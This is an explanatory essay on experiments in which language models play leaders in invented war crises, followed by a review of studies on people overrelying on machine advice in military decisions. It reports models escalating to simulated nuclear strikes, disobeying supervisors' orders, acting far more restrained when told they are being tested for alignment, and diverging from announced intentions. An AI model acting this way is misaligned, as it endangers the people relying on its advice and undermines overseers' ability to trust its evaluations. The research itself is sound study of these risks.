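There is no documented case of AI advice on going to war, so researchers test language models in invented crises. A model reads a description of a dispute, usually with a list of possible actions, and then picks an action or rates its willingness to fight. Researchers can run the same crisis hundreds of times and change one detail at a time, which they could never do with ministers or generals. The results support the worry that the same model can be restrained or aggressive depending on how the question is worded. They are weaker evidence that AI would push leaders towards war.

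### The early experiments

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published the best-known early study in 2024. Five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, played the military or foreign-policy decision-makers of imaginary nations in simulations that involved invasions and cyber attacks. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five showed statistically significant escalation early in the simulations. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, but most of the models occasionally did something violent, or even used nuclear weapons. The worst of the five was a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions or avoid harmful answers, which suggests that such training matters a lot.

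How much a model's rare extreme proposals matter depends on how its output is used. If a model proposes something catastrophic in 1 answer out of 100, the chance of at least one such proposal in 100 answers is about 63%. Software that acts on its own output would eventually carry one out. A staff officer would probably reject an unprompted proposal for a nuclear strike, and is more likely to be misled by a bad recommendation that sounds reasonable.

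A 2025 study by Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 later models, including Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and o1. Some disobeyed their supervisor's orders by launching simulated nuclear strikes, and better reasoning did not reduce the problem. These results are alarming for anyone who wants to let a model control weapons, but they are less useful to a president judging the quality of a model's briefing.

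In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national-security experts the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, reports that the models in this study were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Differences in the personalities of the people involved had little effect on what the models did, which is a serious defect in a system meant to predict a particular foreign leader.

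Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the studies are mainly useful as history. They also did not establish which features of a crisis drove the models' choices.

### What moves a model towards war

Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, used a conjoint experiment, a method from survey research in which the researcher varies several facts in a story independently and calculates how much each one shifts the answer. Chupilkin wrote five scenarios resembling wars of this century, such as a pre-emptive invasion and an attack on a breakaway island. Each contained seven facts that could take a high or a low value, including the chance of quick victory, public support at home and expected civilian deaths. This gave 128 combinations per scenario, or 640 vignettes in total. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, answered each vignette 100 times, rating from 0 to 100 whether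 it would order an invasion.

The average score was 34.9, and about one answer in five was above 50. High domestic support raised the score by about 26 points and a high chance of victory by about 23. International condemnation lowered it by almost 10 points. The other three costs, military deaths, economic damage and civilian deaths, each lowered it by somewhat less, and civilian deaths had the smallest effect. The costs had a larger effect when domestic support and the chance of victory were high, whereas Chupilkin notes that people are commonly thought to pay less attention to costs when they have support at home.

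The ranking depends partly on the numbers Chupilkin chose. "High" military deaths were at least ten times the "low" figure, but "high" civilian deaths meant 10,000 or more and "low" meant up to 5,000. A wider gap might well have made civilian deaths count for more. The highest average score, 43.4, is also hard to interpret. It comes from a scenario in which a partner state asks for help against an invader. The question at the end of every scenario is whether to invade "Country B", but in this one Country B is the partner.

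When Chupilkin repeated the experiment on four other models, domestic support and the chance of victory again mattered most, except that a better chance of victory *lowered* Claude 3.5 Sonnet's willingness to invade. Average scores ranged from 2.1 for GPT-4o to 39.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although he calls the results "remarkably consistent" across models. A leader would care more about that difference than about the shared ranking of factors, because an official's choice of supplier may affect how strongly the AI's advice favors war.

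### One added sentence

The follow-up, Chupilkin's (2026) *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, tested 20 far newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. In the prompt, the model was a national leader who could launch a full-scale war to force another government to change its policy. Analysts forecast whether the probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost would each be low or high. Each model rated all 32 combinations ten times.

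Average willingness to start the war was 20.7 out of 100. This is low, but the United Nations Charter forbids a war for such a purpose, so the legally correct answer was presumably zero. The score does not show that newer models are more peaceful than GPT-4o-mini, because the two experiments used different scenarios and wording.

Chupilkin then repeated the whole experiment with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act according to human goals and values. The average fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing to start the war. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview dropped from 26.8 to 0.06. The models also seemed to weigh the facts differently. Without the sentence, the probability of success had the largest effect in 17 models, whereas with it, civilian victims had the largest effect in 12.

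With the sentence added, civilian victims became the most influential factor in nine models, mainly because the case for war counted for less. The data do not show that the models gave more weight to civilians. After Chupilkin adjusted for the narrower range of scores, the pooled effect of civilian victims had hardly changed, while success, domestic support, military victims and economic cost had all lost much of their influence.

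Nobody would put such a blunt sentence in a real briefing request, and Chupilkin has not tested subtler hints. He also says that the result does not establish deception. It still matters to governments, because a defence ministry will want to test a model before ministers use it. If the prompts are recognisable as a test, the model may respond with much more restraint than it will when an aide asks it a question during a crisis.

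### Payne's nuclear games

Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, studied how AI models behave when an opponent responds to their moves, which a single rating cannot show. He used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

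On every turn, each player assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender, through sanctions and conventional attacks, to a nuclear strike on the enemy's capital and population centres. Both sides moved at the same time. When a player chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with a more extreme one, to imitate accidents and unauthorised acts. Only the player whose action was replaced was informed of the change.

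Payne reports that 95% of the games crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use and 76% reached the level of threats against cities. The table converts his percentages for each model into counts. Each model appears 14 times, because a game against itself counts as two appearances.

| Model | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | Reached the level of threats against cities | Reached all-out nuclear war |
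|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

The figures for tactical use may be slightly too high. Payne ranks the actions by severity and counts everything from a limited nuclear strike upwards, including two higher-ranked options that are only threats. He mentions three cases of such threats before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so the correction would be small.

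Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so by turn 4 of a game about fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice because the accident rule escalated a lesser choice. (A few of the paper's footnotes say that GPT-5.2 chose it, but the main text says otherwise.) Nuclear threats rarely worked. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level actions whose aftermath Payne could observe. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing.

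GPT-5.2 escalated further in games with a deadline. Without one, it lost all four of its matches against other models and typically went no further than moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With one, it won six out of eight, and its highest level of escalation was typically between threatening the enemy's cities and giving a final warning. Payne suspects that this comes from training with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. In his view, such training makes restraint the default, but enough pressure can override it. He acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this.

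The scenarios with deadlines also had different storylines. They included an imminent nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government, while the open-ended scenarios were about alliances and rising powers. The prompt for the first-strike scenario included the sentence "Success requires decisive nuclear action", and another prompt included the phrase "all options must be considered". A model that followed these instructions would have appeared hawkish. Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest of the story.

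The rules also rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two actions, and a large enough lead ended the game. Strategic nuclear threats earned less until a player had used a nuclear weapon. Casualties did not affect who won. Players did not see the numerical values of their options, but they could see the territory shift after every turn. Human players who wanted to win would also have had good reason to escalate, and these rules make the complete absence of concessions much less surprising.

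The scoring cannot explain the differences between models, though. Payne ran one scenario, about a leader's credibility with allies, with several pairs of models. The game between Claude and Gemini lasted 16 turns and escalated to threats against cities. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns and never went further than announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. These are single games, so the exact numbers mean little, but they show that the same rules did not make every model behave the same way.

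### People escalate too

A finding that models escalate is hard to interpret without knowing what people would have done. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people, using four training exercises that groups of students at American universities had already played. Three were about international tensions over Greenland and the Arctic, between the United States and China, and in the Middle East. The fourth was about an American wildfire. Each group represented a government or an organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round from a menu of actions that instructors had graded by severity. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1, then received the same briefings and menus.

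The models picked the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time in the first round, and between 16% and 33% in the second. Both students and models chose more severe actions in the second round. The size of the increase varied among the models, with the students somewhere in the middle. Much of this increase may come from the design of the exercise, because instructors wrote the options, and harsher options in the second round would have led everyone to choose more severe actions. Most of the options, such as sanctions, surveillance and military exercises, were well short of war.

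The models' written explanations sounded calmer than their choices. About a third of the explanations appealed mainly to "strategic stability and de-escalation", and the paper concludes that the models reason in a stabilising, risk-averse way. But that category covers deterrence and the balance of power as well as avoiding conflict, so a call to calm the crisis and a call to show strength could both count towards it. Another language model, GPT-4o, sorted the explanations, and people checked only a sample. The study does show that moderate language is a poor guide to how severe a recommendation is, and a minister who skimmed the explanations could have missed that the actions were getting harsher.

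Comparisons with humans have given mixed results, which do not justify a general claim that AI is more warlike than people. The experts in Lamparth's study were less aggressive than the 2024 models. Solopova and colleagues compared newer models with students, who also escalated and were not milder than every model. The students were not heads of government, and no one in either study would have had to live with a real war.

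### From playing a leader to advising one

In all of these experiments the model had to choose the action, whereas an adviser leaves that choice to the leader. Payne also gave his fictional leaders personalities, and one was unpredictable, dramatic and keen to prove his country's equality with its rival. A model that plays this leader aggressively may be following its prompt, and may give sober advice when an analyst asks for it. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and he presents the games partly as a tool for studying crises.

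This is a good objection, but it doesn't apply to one likely use of AI in government. When staff use a model to imitate a foreign leader, the model is supposed to play a head of state. If it makes every leader more aggressive than the real one, it will predict attacks that aren't coming. Lamparth's finding about personalities also matters here, because a model that plays cautious and reckless leaders in much the same way is useless for this purpose.

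Critics can also point out that the menus of options were artificial. Chupilkin's models could only indicate how willing they were to invade, and could not propose a blockade, a secret offer or another week of talks. Payne's menu was much wider and included proposing a ceasefire, but his scoring penalized that. Real leaders can invent new options, but staff papers also narrow the choice before a leader sees it, and real crises have deadlines, some of them made up by people who want a quick decision. An official who writes "we have 12 hours to act" in a question to a model unintentionally recreates part of Payne's experiment.

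The experiments also had no user asking the model for advice. Real users have opinions, and a language model may tend to agree with them (sycophancy). A president who already wants to strike might get more support for it than any of these studies would suggest, and a reluctant one might get less. A model's average score for warlikeness, measured without a user, is therefore a weak predictor of the advice it would give either president.

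A low escalation score does not mean that a model gives good advice. In Payne's open-ended games, opponents learned that GPT-5.2 would not escalate and took advantage of this. His scoring exaggerates how much a player loses by showing restraint, but real aggressors sometimes exploit restraint too. A model that always recommended waiting would serve a threatened government badly, and researchers who treat every escalation as a failure will not notice this fault.

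*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* goes further than any of the experiments, arguing that there is no way to verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. That is a strong reason not to give a model control of weapons. For models used as advisers, the more useful finding is that they are sensitive to framing, which appeared in Lamparth's comparison with experts, Payne's games and Chupilkin's test of 20 current models. These studies used different methods and generations of model, so the finding probably carries over to real use. Each study's figure for how often a model goes to war depends on its particular prompt and rules, and probably would not hold outside the simulation.

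### When both sides rely on AI

Even good advice from AI could cause trouble if both governments in a crisis were using it. Much of what states do in a crisis is meant to send a message. Erskine and Miller point out that when a state judges whether its adversary will fight, it assumes that "human deliberation, human forbearance, human fears" guide the adversary's choices. They add that states rely on shared habits of communication, including signals meant to calm a conflict. If software makes or shapes one side's choices, the other side may misread them by looking for human intentions that aren't there.

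A patrol ship fires a warning shot across another vessel's bow to show that it could have hit the vessel but chose not to, and that the other captain still has time to turn away. Erskine and Miller cite a scenario by the legal scholar Ashley Deeks in which the actions of autonomous underwater vehicles lead to an unintended war, partly because one of them cannot interpret a warning shot. A similar error could reach human decision-makers through a decision-support system. If the software classifies the shot as "hostile fire" in its summary, ministers will be discussing an attack, possibly without anyone in the room knowing that the shot was meant to miss.

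Delay can also send a message. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet forces in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's authorisation, killing its pilot. President Kennedy's advisers had earlier agreed to bomb a missile site if this happened, but Kennedy decided to wait, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev accepted a settlement the next day. An observer who saw only that the Americans had failed to carry out their plan might have concluded they were losing their nerve.

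Claude made this kind of inference in one of Payne's games. It was far ahead on turn 11 of 12, and it took GPT-5.2's failure to follow through on a nuclear threat as a sign that "their resolve may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won. GPT-5.2 also misread Claude. Claude often did more than it had announced once a game reached nuclear levels, and GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration", although Claude described at least some of these escalations as deliberate in its private notes. People also misread one another, but they have some experience of how other people behave under stress and very little of how a foreign government behaves when it is following a model's advice.

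Accidents made the players' intentions harder to judge. At least one occurred in 86% of the games, and the opponent saw only the more extreme action that resulted. In its notes on one game, Claude treated its own accident as possible cover for deliberate nuclear posturing. Payne deliberately kept accidents private, whereas real leaders can call each other to explain. But an explanation only helps if the other side believes it, and in these games the models' actions matched their announcements between 50% and 75% of the time.

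*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report from the American think tank RAND, describes a related problem in a wargame held before language models were widely used. Human players commanded forces that included many autonomous systems, and the speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. The players also signalled resolve by changing how much autonomy they gave their systems, which is risky if the other side misses the signal or mistakes it for preparation to attack. Because the wargame concerned automated forces under human command, it provides no direct evidence about AI advice.

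Misreading could do the most damage in deterrence. The theory holds that a state will not attack if it expects unbearable retaliation, so deterrence relies on leaders being afraid and acting cautiously. Erskine and Miller report Zatsepina's argument that AI disrupts this assumption by making nuclear decisions faster, harder to understand and subject to algorithmic bias. However, Payne cites work by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz which suggests that automated nuclear threats may be more credible, because people have less power to call them off. Such threats might deter an attack under ordinary conditions, but they would leave less room to stop during an accident or a misunderstanding.

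*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* gives reasons to be less worried. Armed forces test their systems and want them to work, and leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. The article predicts that governments will take fewer dangerous risks with AI the more confident they are that their nuclear forces would survive a first strike. It also acknowledges that faster conventional warfare could frighten a less secure government into launching on warning or letting commanders decide in advance, and that the evidence cannot yet settle the matter. Leaders' desire to stay in control does limit automated retaliation but, like the nuclear pledges, it doesn't stop them from taking a model's advice.

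## Overreliance on machine advice

A model's bad advice does harm only if people act on it. In some experiments people follow worthless machine advice most of the time, and in others they rarely do. This seems to depend largely on whether they can check the advice themselves, and a government deciding whether to use force often cannot.

### What counts as overreliance

Overreliance means following machine advice more than its reliability in the case at hand warrants. In *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) treat overreliance as a behaviour and distinguish it from trust, which is an attitude. An aide who distrusts a chatbot may still paste its answer into a briefing because there is no time to write another, while a minister who admires AI may never read what it produces. Automation bias, the tendency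 to accept a machine's output in place of one's own checking and judgement, is one cause of overreliance, although many researchers use the two terms interchangeably.

Following a machine closely can be the right decision. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, whom the US Navy tells to keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from aircraft carriers. The flight computer sets the angle better than they can, and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. A bad outcome does not prove overreliance either, because following a system that is right 80% of the time may be the best choice available even when it turns out to be wrong. An observer needs to know how often the system is right about similar questions before calling a leader's deference excessive, and hardly anyone knows this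 for forecasts of what an adversary will do in a crisis.

An error of commission is acting on a machine's wrong output. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes this partly to faults in the automated identification of aircraft and partly to an established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings. Boarding the Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake would also have been an error of commission.

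An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, a government might stop watching a border closely because its warning software had issued no alerts for months, and then miss a military build-up that its own analysts would have noticed. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people using a very reliable but imperfect computer aid in a simulated flight task missed events that it failed to report, and followed its wrong recommendations even when accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it. People without the aid did better at monitoring. Omissions often come from complacency, a lapse of attention in which people stop monitoring a system because it has worked well so far.

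Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject machine advice even when it is better than one's own judgement, can be as deadly as overreliance. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

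### Why people defer

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* attributes overreliance partly to people avoiding the effort of checking when it seems unnecessary, and partly to their belief that AI is trustworthy. In one of its experiments, people who had sorted images with help from a biased AI kept making the AI's characteristic mistake after the help ended, and extended it to ambiguous cases. An intelligence officer who has worked with a biased system could therefore repeat its mistakes in a meeting where nobody is using AI.

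Lack of time has a similar effect. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that even skilled professionals may accept a model's output without checking it when a task demands more time or attention than they have. Their examples include lawyers who filed a court document citing six cases that a language model had invented. The lawyers could have looked up the cases, but an adviser who reads that a foreign leader "will probably back down" has no comparable source to check.

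Machine outputs can also seem objective. When a colleague says "about 60%", listeners can allow for that person's opinions and career interests, but the same figure on a screen seems to have no author. VRYAN's single score may have appealed to Soviet leaders for a similar reason. Good performance also increases overreliance. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Improving a system may therefore reduce its mistakes while making people less likely to catch those that remain.

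Language models write fluently, and Ibrahim and colleagues point out that they imitate experts, with citations and a confident tone, and produce fabricated claims in the same style as true ones. Erskine and Miller say the models cannot deliberate, understand what they write or reflect on it, and worry that leaders will mistake their output for truth-seeking, reasoned and even ethical judgement and will defer to it more readily.

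That last claim is open to dispute. Kahn notes that a version of Gemini reached gold-medal standard at an international programming contest in September 2025, and it is hard to describe how a system solves new problems of that difficulty without using a word like "reasoning". But ministers don't have to decide whether a system reasons to know whether they are relying on it too much. People are right to rely on thermometers, which don't reason at all, and a model that reasons very well can still be wrong about Tehran because it lacks the relevant facts.

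### When a human check improves the result

Suppose a system answers a question with two possible answers, such as whether a convoy is carrying missiles. It is right in a share *a* of cases. The person who makes the final decision follows it in a share *r* of the cases where it is right and a share *w* of the cases where it is wrong. With only two options, rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one, so:

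$$\text{team accuracy} = a \cdot r + (1-a)\cdot(1-w)$$

Suppose a system is right 80% of the time, and an official follows 98% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones. In 1,000 cases, the system makes 200 mistakes. The official catches 10 of them but overrules 16 right answers, so the team gets 794 cases right, compared with 800 for the system alone. A more sceptical official who follows 90% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones overrules 80 right answers but catches 100 mistakes, so the team gets 820 cases right.

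The person improves on the machine only by catching more errors than they introduce. Rearranging the formula shows how hard this is:

$$\frac{1-w}{1-r} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

To improve on the accuracy of a system that is right 80% of the time, a person has to reject its wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which they reject its right ones. If the system is right 95% of the time, the rate has to be more than 19 times as high.

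| System's accuracy | Follows it when right | Follows it when wrong | Team's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 98% | 95% | 79.4% |
| 80% | 90% | 90% | 74% |
| 80% | 90% | 50% | 82% |
| 60% | 90% | 50% | 74% |
| 95% | 90% | 50% | 88% |

In the second row, the official is sceptical but can't tell good advice from bad, and does more damage than the one who approves nearly everything. In the last three rows, an official with the same habits uses three different systems, and greatly improves a poor system, slightly improves a decent one and makes an excellent one worse. Having an official approve a machine's recommendations therefore makes the answers more accurate only if the official can tell when the machine is wrong. Kahn reaches a similar conclusion from the history of aviation, and says the phrase "human in the loop" creates a false sense of security.

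The formula compares the team with the machine, but a leader may care more about how the team compares with people working alone. If the official would have been right only 65% of the time without the system, then even careless deference, which is right 79.4% of the time, is a large improvement. The formula also counts every error equally, although mistakenly starting a war is a different kind of error from mistakenly waiting another day.

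Experiments in other fields suggest that the difficulty is real. A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combinations did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, and combinations did better in tasks that involved creating something. Adding the AI helped when people were better than it to begin with. This fits the formula, since people who are good at a task are more likely to recognise a bad answer. The experiments dated from 2020 to mid-2023, so most tested systems much weaker than today's, and none of the findings is specific to war.

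### Worthless advice about whether to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how people respond to an adviser whose recommendations are random. Participants played a drone operator. They saw eight greyscale pictures of places, each shown for about two-thirds of a second with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed with them half of the time and disagreed half of the time, regardless of whether they were right. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The instructions reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

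In the first experiment, with 135 university participants, people reversed their identification in 58% of the cases where the robot disagreed. In the second, with 423 people online, they did so in 67%. Decisions about whether to fire changed about as often. When the robot disagreed, accuracy fell from an initial 72% to 54% in the first experiment, and from 65% to 41%, which is below chance, in the second. The robot disagreed only half the time, and people almost never changed an answer it agreed with, so accuracy over all decisions fell about half as much, from 72% to about 63% in the first experiment.

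Holbrook and colleagues describe this as a strong tendency to overtrust, and participants clearly did trust the robot more than its actual reliability warranted. But they had been told only that the robot could make mistakes, not how often, and they never learned whether any answer was correct. Participants in the second experiment rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, and anyone who believed that was right to change their answer.

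The participants also could not easily have worked out that the advice was random. If a person is right 70% of the time and an independent adviser is right 80% of the time, they would disagree in about 38% of cases, or four or five times in 12 trials. The random robot disagreed six times. Few people would notice that difference, and it would be weak evidence that the advice was random. The experiments therefore show that people assume a machine is competent when they have no evidence either way, not that they ignore evidence of its incompetence. A government that buys an untested forecasting tool would similarly have little evidence of whether it works.

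The robot's appearance had surprisingly little effect on how often people gave way to it. In the first experiment, it made no difference whether people met a life-sized humanoid robot in the room or saw a projection of it. In the second, people reversed their answers in 68% of disagreements with an animated humanoid, 69% with a talking machine that had no human form, and 65% with a machine that only displayed its verdict in a text box. Conversation seems to have added a little to the machine's influence, and a human shape nothing more. People who rated the robot as more intelligent gave way more often. Erskine and Miller are right that perceptions of a system's mind affect deference, but these results suggest that people defer almost as much to a plain text box. The task was to classify pictures, which people may expect any computer to do well, and a human manner might matter more when the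 machine is judging another leader's intentions.

### When people can check

In a 2024 journal article, Horowitz and Kahn reported a much larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to say whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either having completed extensive testing or still undergoing it. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

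People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Random advice contradicts a first answer about half the time, so they switched in at most about 46% of disagreements, less often than in Holbrook's experiments. The main finding is that switching varied with people's familiarity with AI, measured by an index of knowledge, exposure and experience. People with the least background switched to the AI's answer 20% of the time, those with a moderate background 25%, and those with the most 16%. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this.

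The curve is plausible, but it does not quite measure bias, because it shows how often people switched answers whether or not the advice was right, and switching to a correct answer is not bias. Its upper end is also based on few people, since the average score on the index was 0.23 out of 1 and only 25 of roughly 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. A separate result provides better evidence that knowledge helped. Among people who had done badly during practice, accuracy in using the AI's advice rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased.

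More skilled participants relied less on the AI's advice. Those who got every practice round wrong switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect practice scores.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison covered the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide to the aircraft's features. After wrong advice from the AI, members of the public switched to the wrong answer about 18% of the time and cadets about 8%. These figures are adjusted for differences such as sex and practice scores. Cadets also rightly gave more weight to advisers that had been thoroughly tested, changing their answers almost twice as often as they did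 when the adviser had not been. Whether the adviser was human made little difference.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI explain the difference between the cadets and the public. Their analysis only partly supports this, because AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice once they controlled for which group a person belonged to. The cadets' result also depends on only 20 errors. The cadets all attended an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. The public also answered in 2022, three years before the cadets and before most people had used a chatbot.

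The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. This figure probably overstates algorithm aversion by including many trials in which the person's first answer was already right. The study counts 718 of the public's 1,592 trials as aversion, and about half of the 1,592 must have involved correct advice. If all 718 were real rejections, people would have refused good advice about nine times out of ten. The comparison of how often the two groups followed wrong advice is much more informative.

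Cadets followed wrong advice 8% of the time, while Holbrook's participants reversed their answers in 58% to 67% of disagreements. The figures are not fully comparable, because some of the cadets' wrong advice confirmed a first answer that was already wrong. The difference may also reflect what people could check the advice against. The cadets had just seen the aircraft's features and had a guide to compare them with, whereas Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of a symbol. This explanation is tentative, because no single experiment has varied this factor while holding everything else constant. If it is right, an adviser reading an AI's count of ships in a satellite picture resembles the cadets, and one reading its forecast of a foreign leader's reaction resembles Holbrook's participants.

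### Officers who distrust the machine

Professional soldiers may instead be reluctant to follow machine advice. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real AI system for recommending targets. The experiments found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Showing users more about the basis for a recommendation reduced the aversion, which is an improvement only if the recommendations are good.

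A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) pointed out a tension between this result and the reports of 20-second approvals by Lavender users, and wondered whether people behave differently when researchers are watching. Kahn and colleagues think instead that the early reports of seconds-long decisions were probably wrong, and that officers' use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence their commanders had decided to accept. If so, officers deferred to the system because of policy rather than psychological bias. Governments could make the same choice, for example by instructing officials to treat a system's warning as true unless they can disprove it, and individual scepticism would not correct that.

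*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military moral dilemmas, also found distrust. One participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of those advised by a robot mentioned following it blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons. These self-reports are weak evidence against automation bias, because people who defer to a machine may believe they reached the conclusion themselves.

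Only one of these studies, *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026), set out to examine senior officers' trust in AI at the level where leaders debate using force. It surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, most between 36 and 55 years old. Each officer saw nine imaginary AI systems with randomly varied features and rated them from strong distrust to strong trust. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. Officers also trusted AI more when it served purposes other than strikes, when people kept some control over it and when international rules governed it.

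Lushenko concludes that officers' trust depends on a careful balance of considerations, and sees this as evidence against the claim that they defer to machines uncritically. The study cannot show this, because the officers gave opinions about descriptions of systems and never received a recommendation that they could follow or reject. Someone can prefer precise and regulated AI in a survey and still approve a bad forecast in a crisis. The survey also described hypothetical technologies that the US Army was using in a large war already under way, with attributes such as the number of civilians killed. Judging these is quite different from judging a recommendation on whether to start a war.

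### From the laboratory to the cabinet room

Horowitz and Kahn chose aircraft identification partly because fairly junior personnel do it, and they note that it is not a task for White House officials. Their participants differ greatly from a head of government, which could make overreliance either more or less likely.

Leaders usually have more than ten seconds to decide. They also hold strong views with great confidence, and confident people resisted the machine in these experiments. In Holbrook's first experiment, people who kept their answers when the robot disagreed had been 66% confident beforehand, while those who changed their answers had been 49% confident. High stakes also seem to increase aversion to machine advice, if the Israeli results apply more widely. A president who has spent a career forming opinions about an adversary may ignore a forecast that contradicts them.

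Agreement from the machine is more worrying. Participants whose answer the robot confirmed became about 16 percentage points more confident, although its agreement was random. A study that counts only changed answers would miss this effect. A leader inclined to strike who receives similar confirmation may stop asking questions, send fewer messages to the other side and see less reason to wait. A sycophantic language model would agree more often than the robot did.

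Decisions to use military force are rare, which makes it harder for leaders to learn how far to trust a system. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) had 26 people play a naval battle game with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defence. Each game involved up to seven linked decisions. After a bad result, players often blamed the wrong adviser and changed decisions that had little to do with the failure. The sample is small, but these players got six games in about an hour and a score after each. A president gets far less practice and no score, and may have more than two systems to judge.

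Every experiment on advice described here told participants whether the advice came from an AI. A head of government is more likely to receive a paper from an official, who received an assessment from an analyst, who asked a chatbot. The analyst may rely too much on the chatbot, while the leader relies on the analyst as usual. According to CNN, the false report about the Chinese ship spread in roughly this way. Staff can also catch errors, because each of them has a chance to question the claim, but they are less likely to do so if each assumes that someone earlier has checked it. Group discussion might expose a mistake, or members might suppress their doubts to preserve agreement (groupthink).

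Political advice is also rarely just one of two answers. For a numerical forecast, researchers can measure the "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves towards the adviser's figure as a share of the initial gap. If a minister puts the chance of attack at 20%, reads a system's estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, the weight is 30/40, or 0.75. Whether that is too much depends on how much better the system's forecasts are than the minister's, which usually nobody knows. Ibrahim and colleagues say that such measures are poorly suited to language models, because a long answer can be partly right and people can adopt some of it without noticing. The omissions in a four-page assessment might influence a cabinet more than its contents.

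None of these experiments tested AI advice on a serving head of government or on a group deciding whether to start using force. The military experiments did not measure errors of omission, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not. None of them followed a machine's claim through several layers of staff to see whether the last people to receive it believed it more or less than the first person to read it.

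## Leaders' biases, groupthink and the loss of skill

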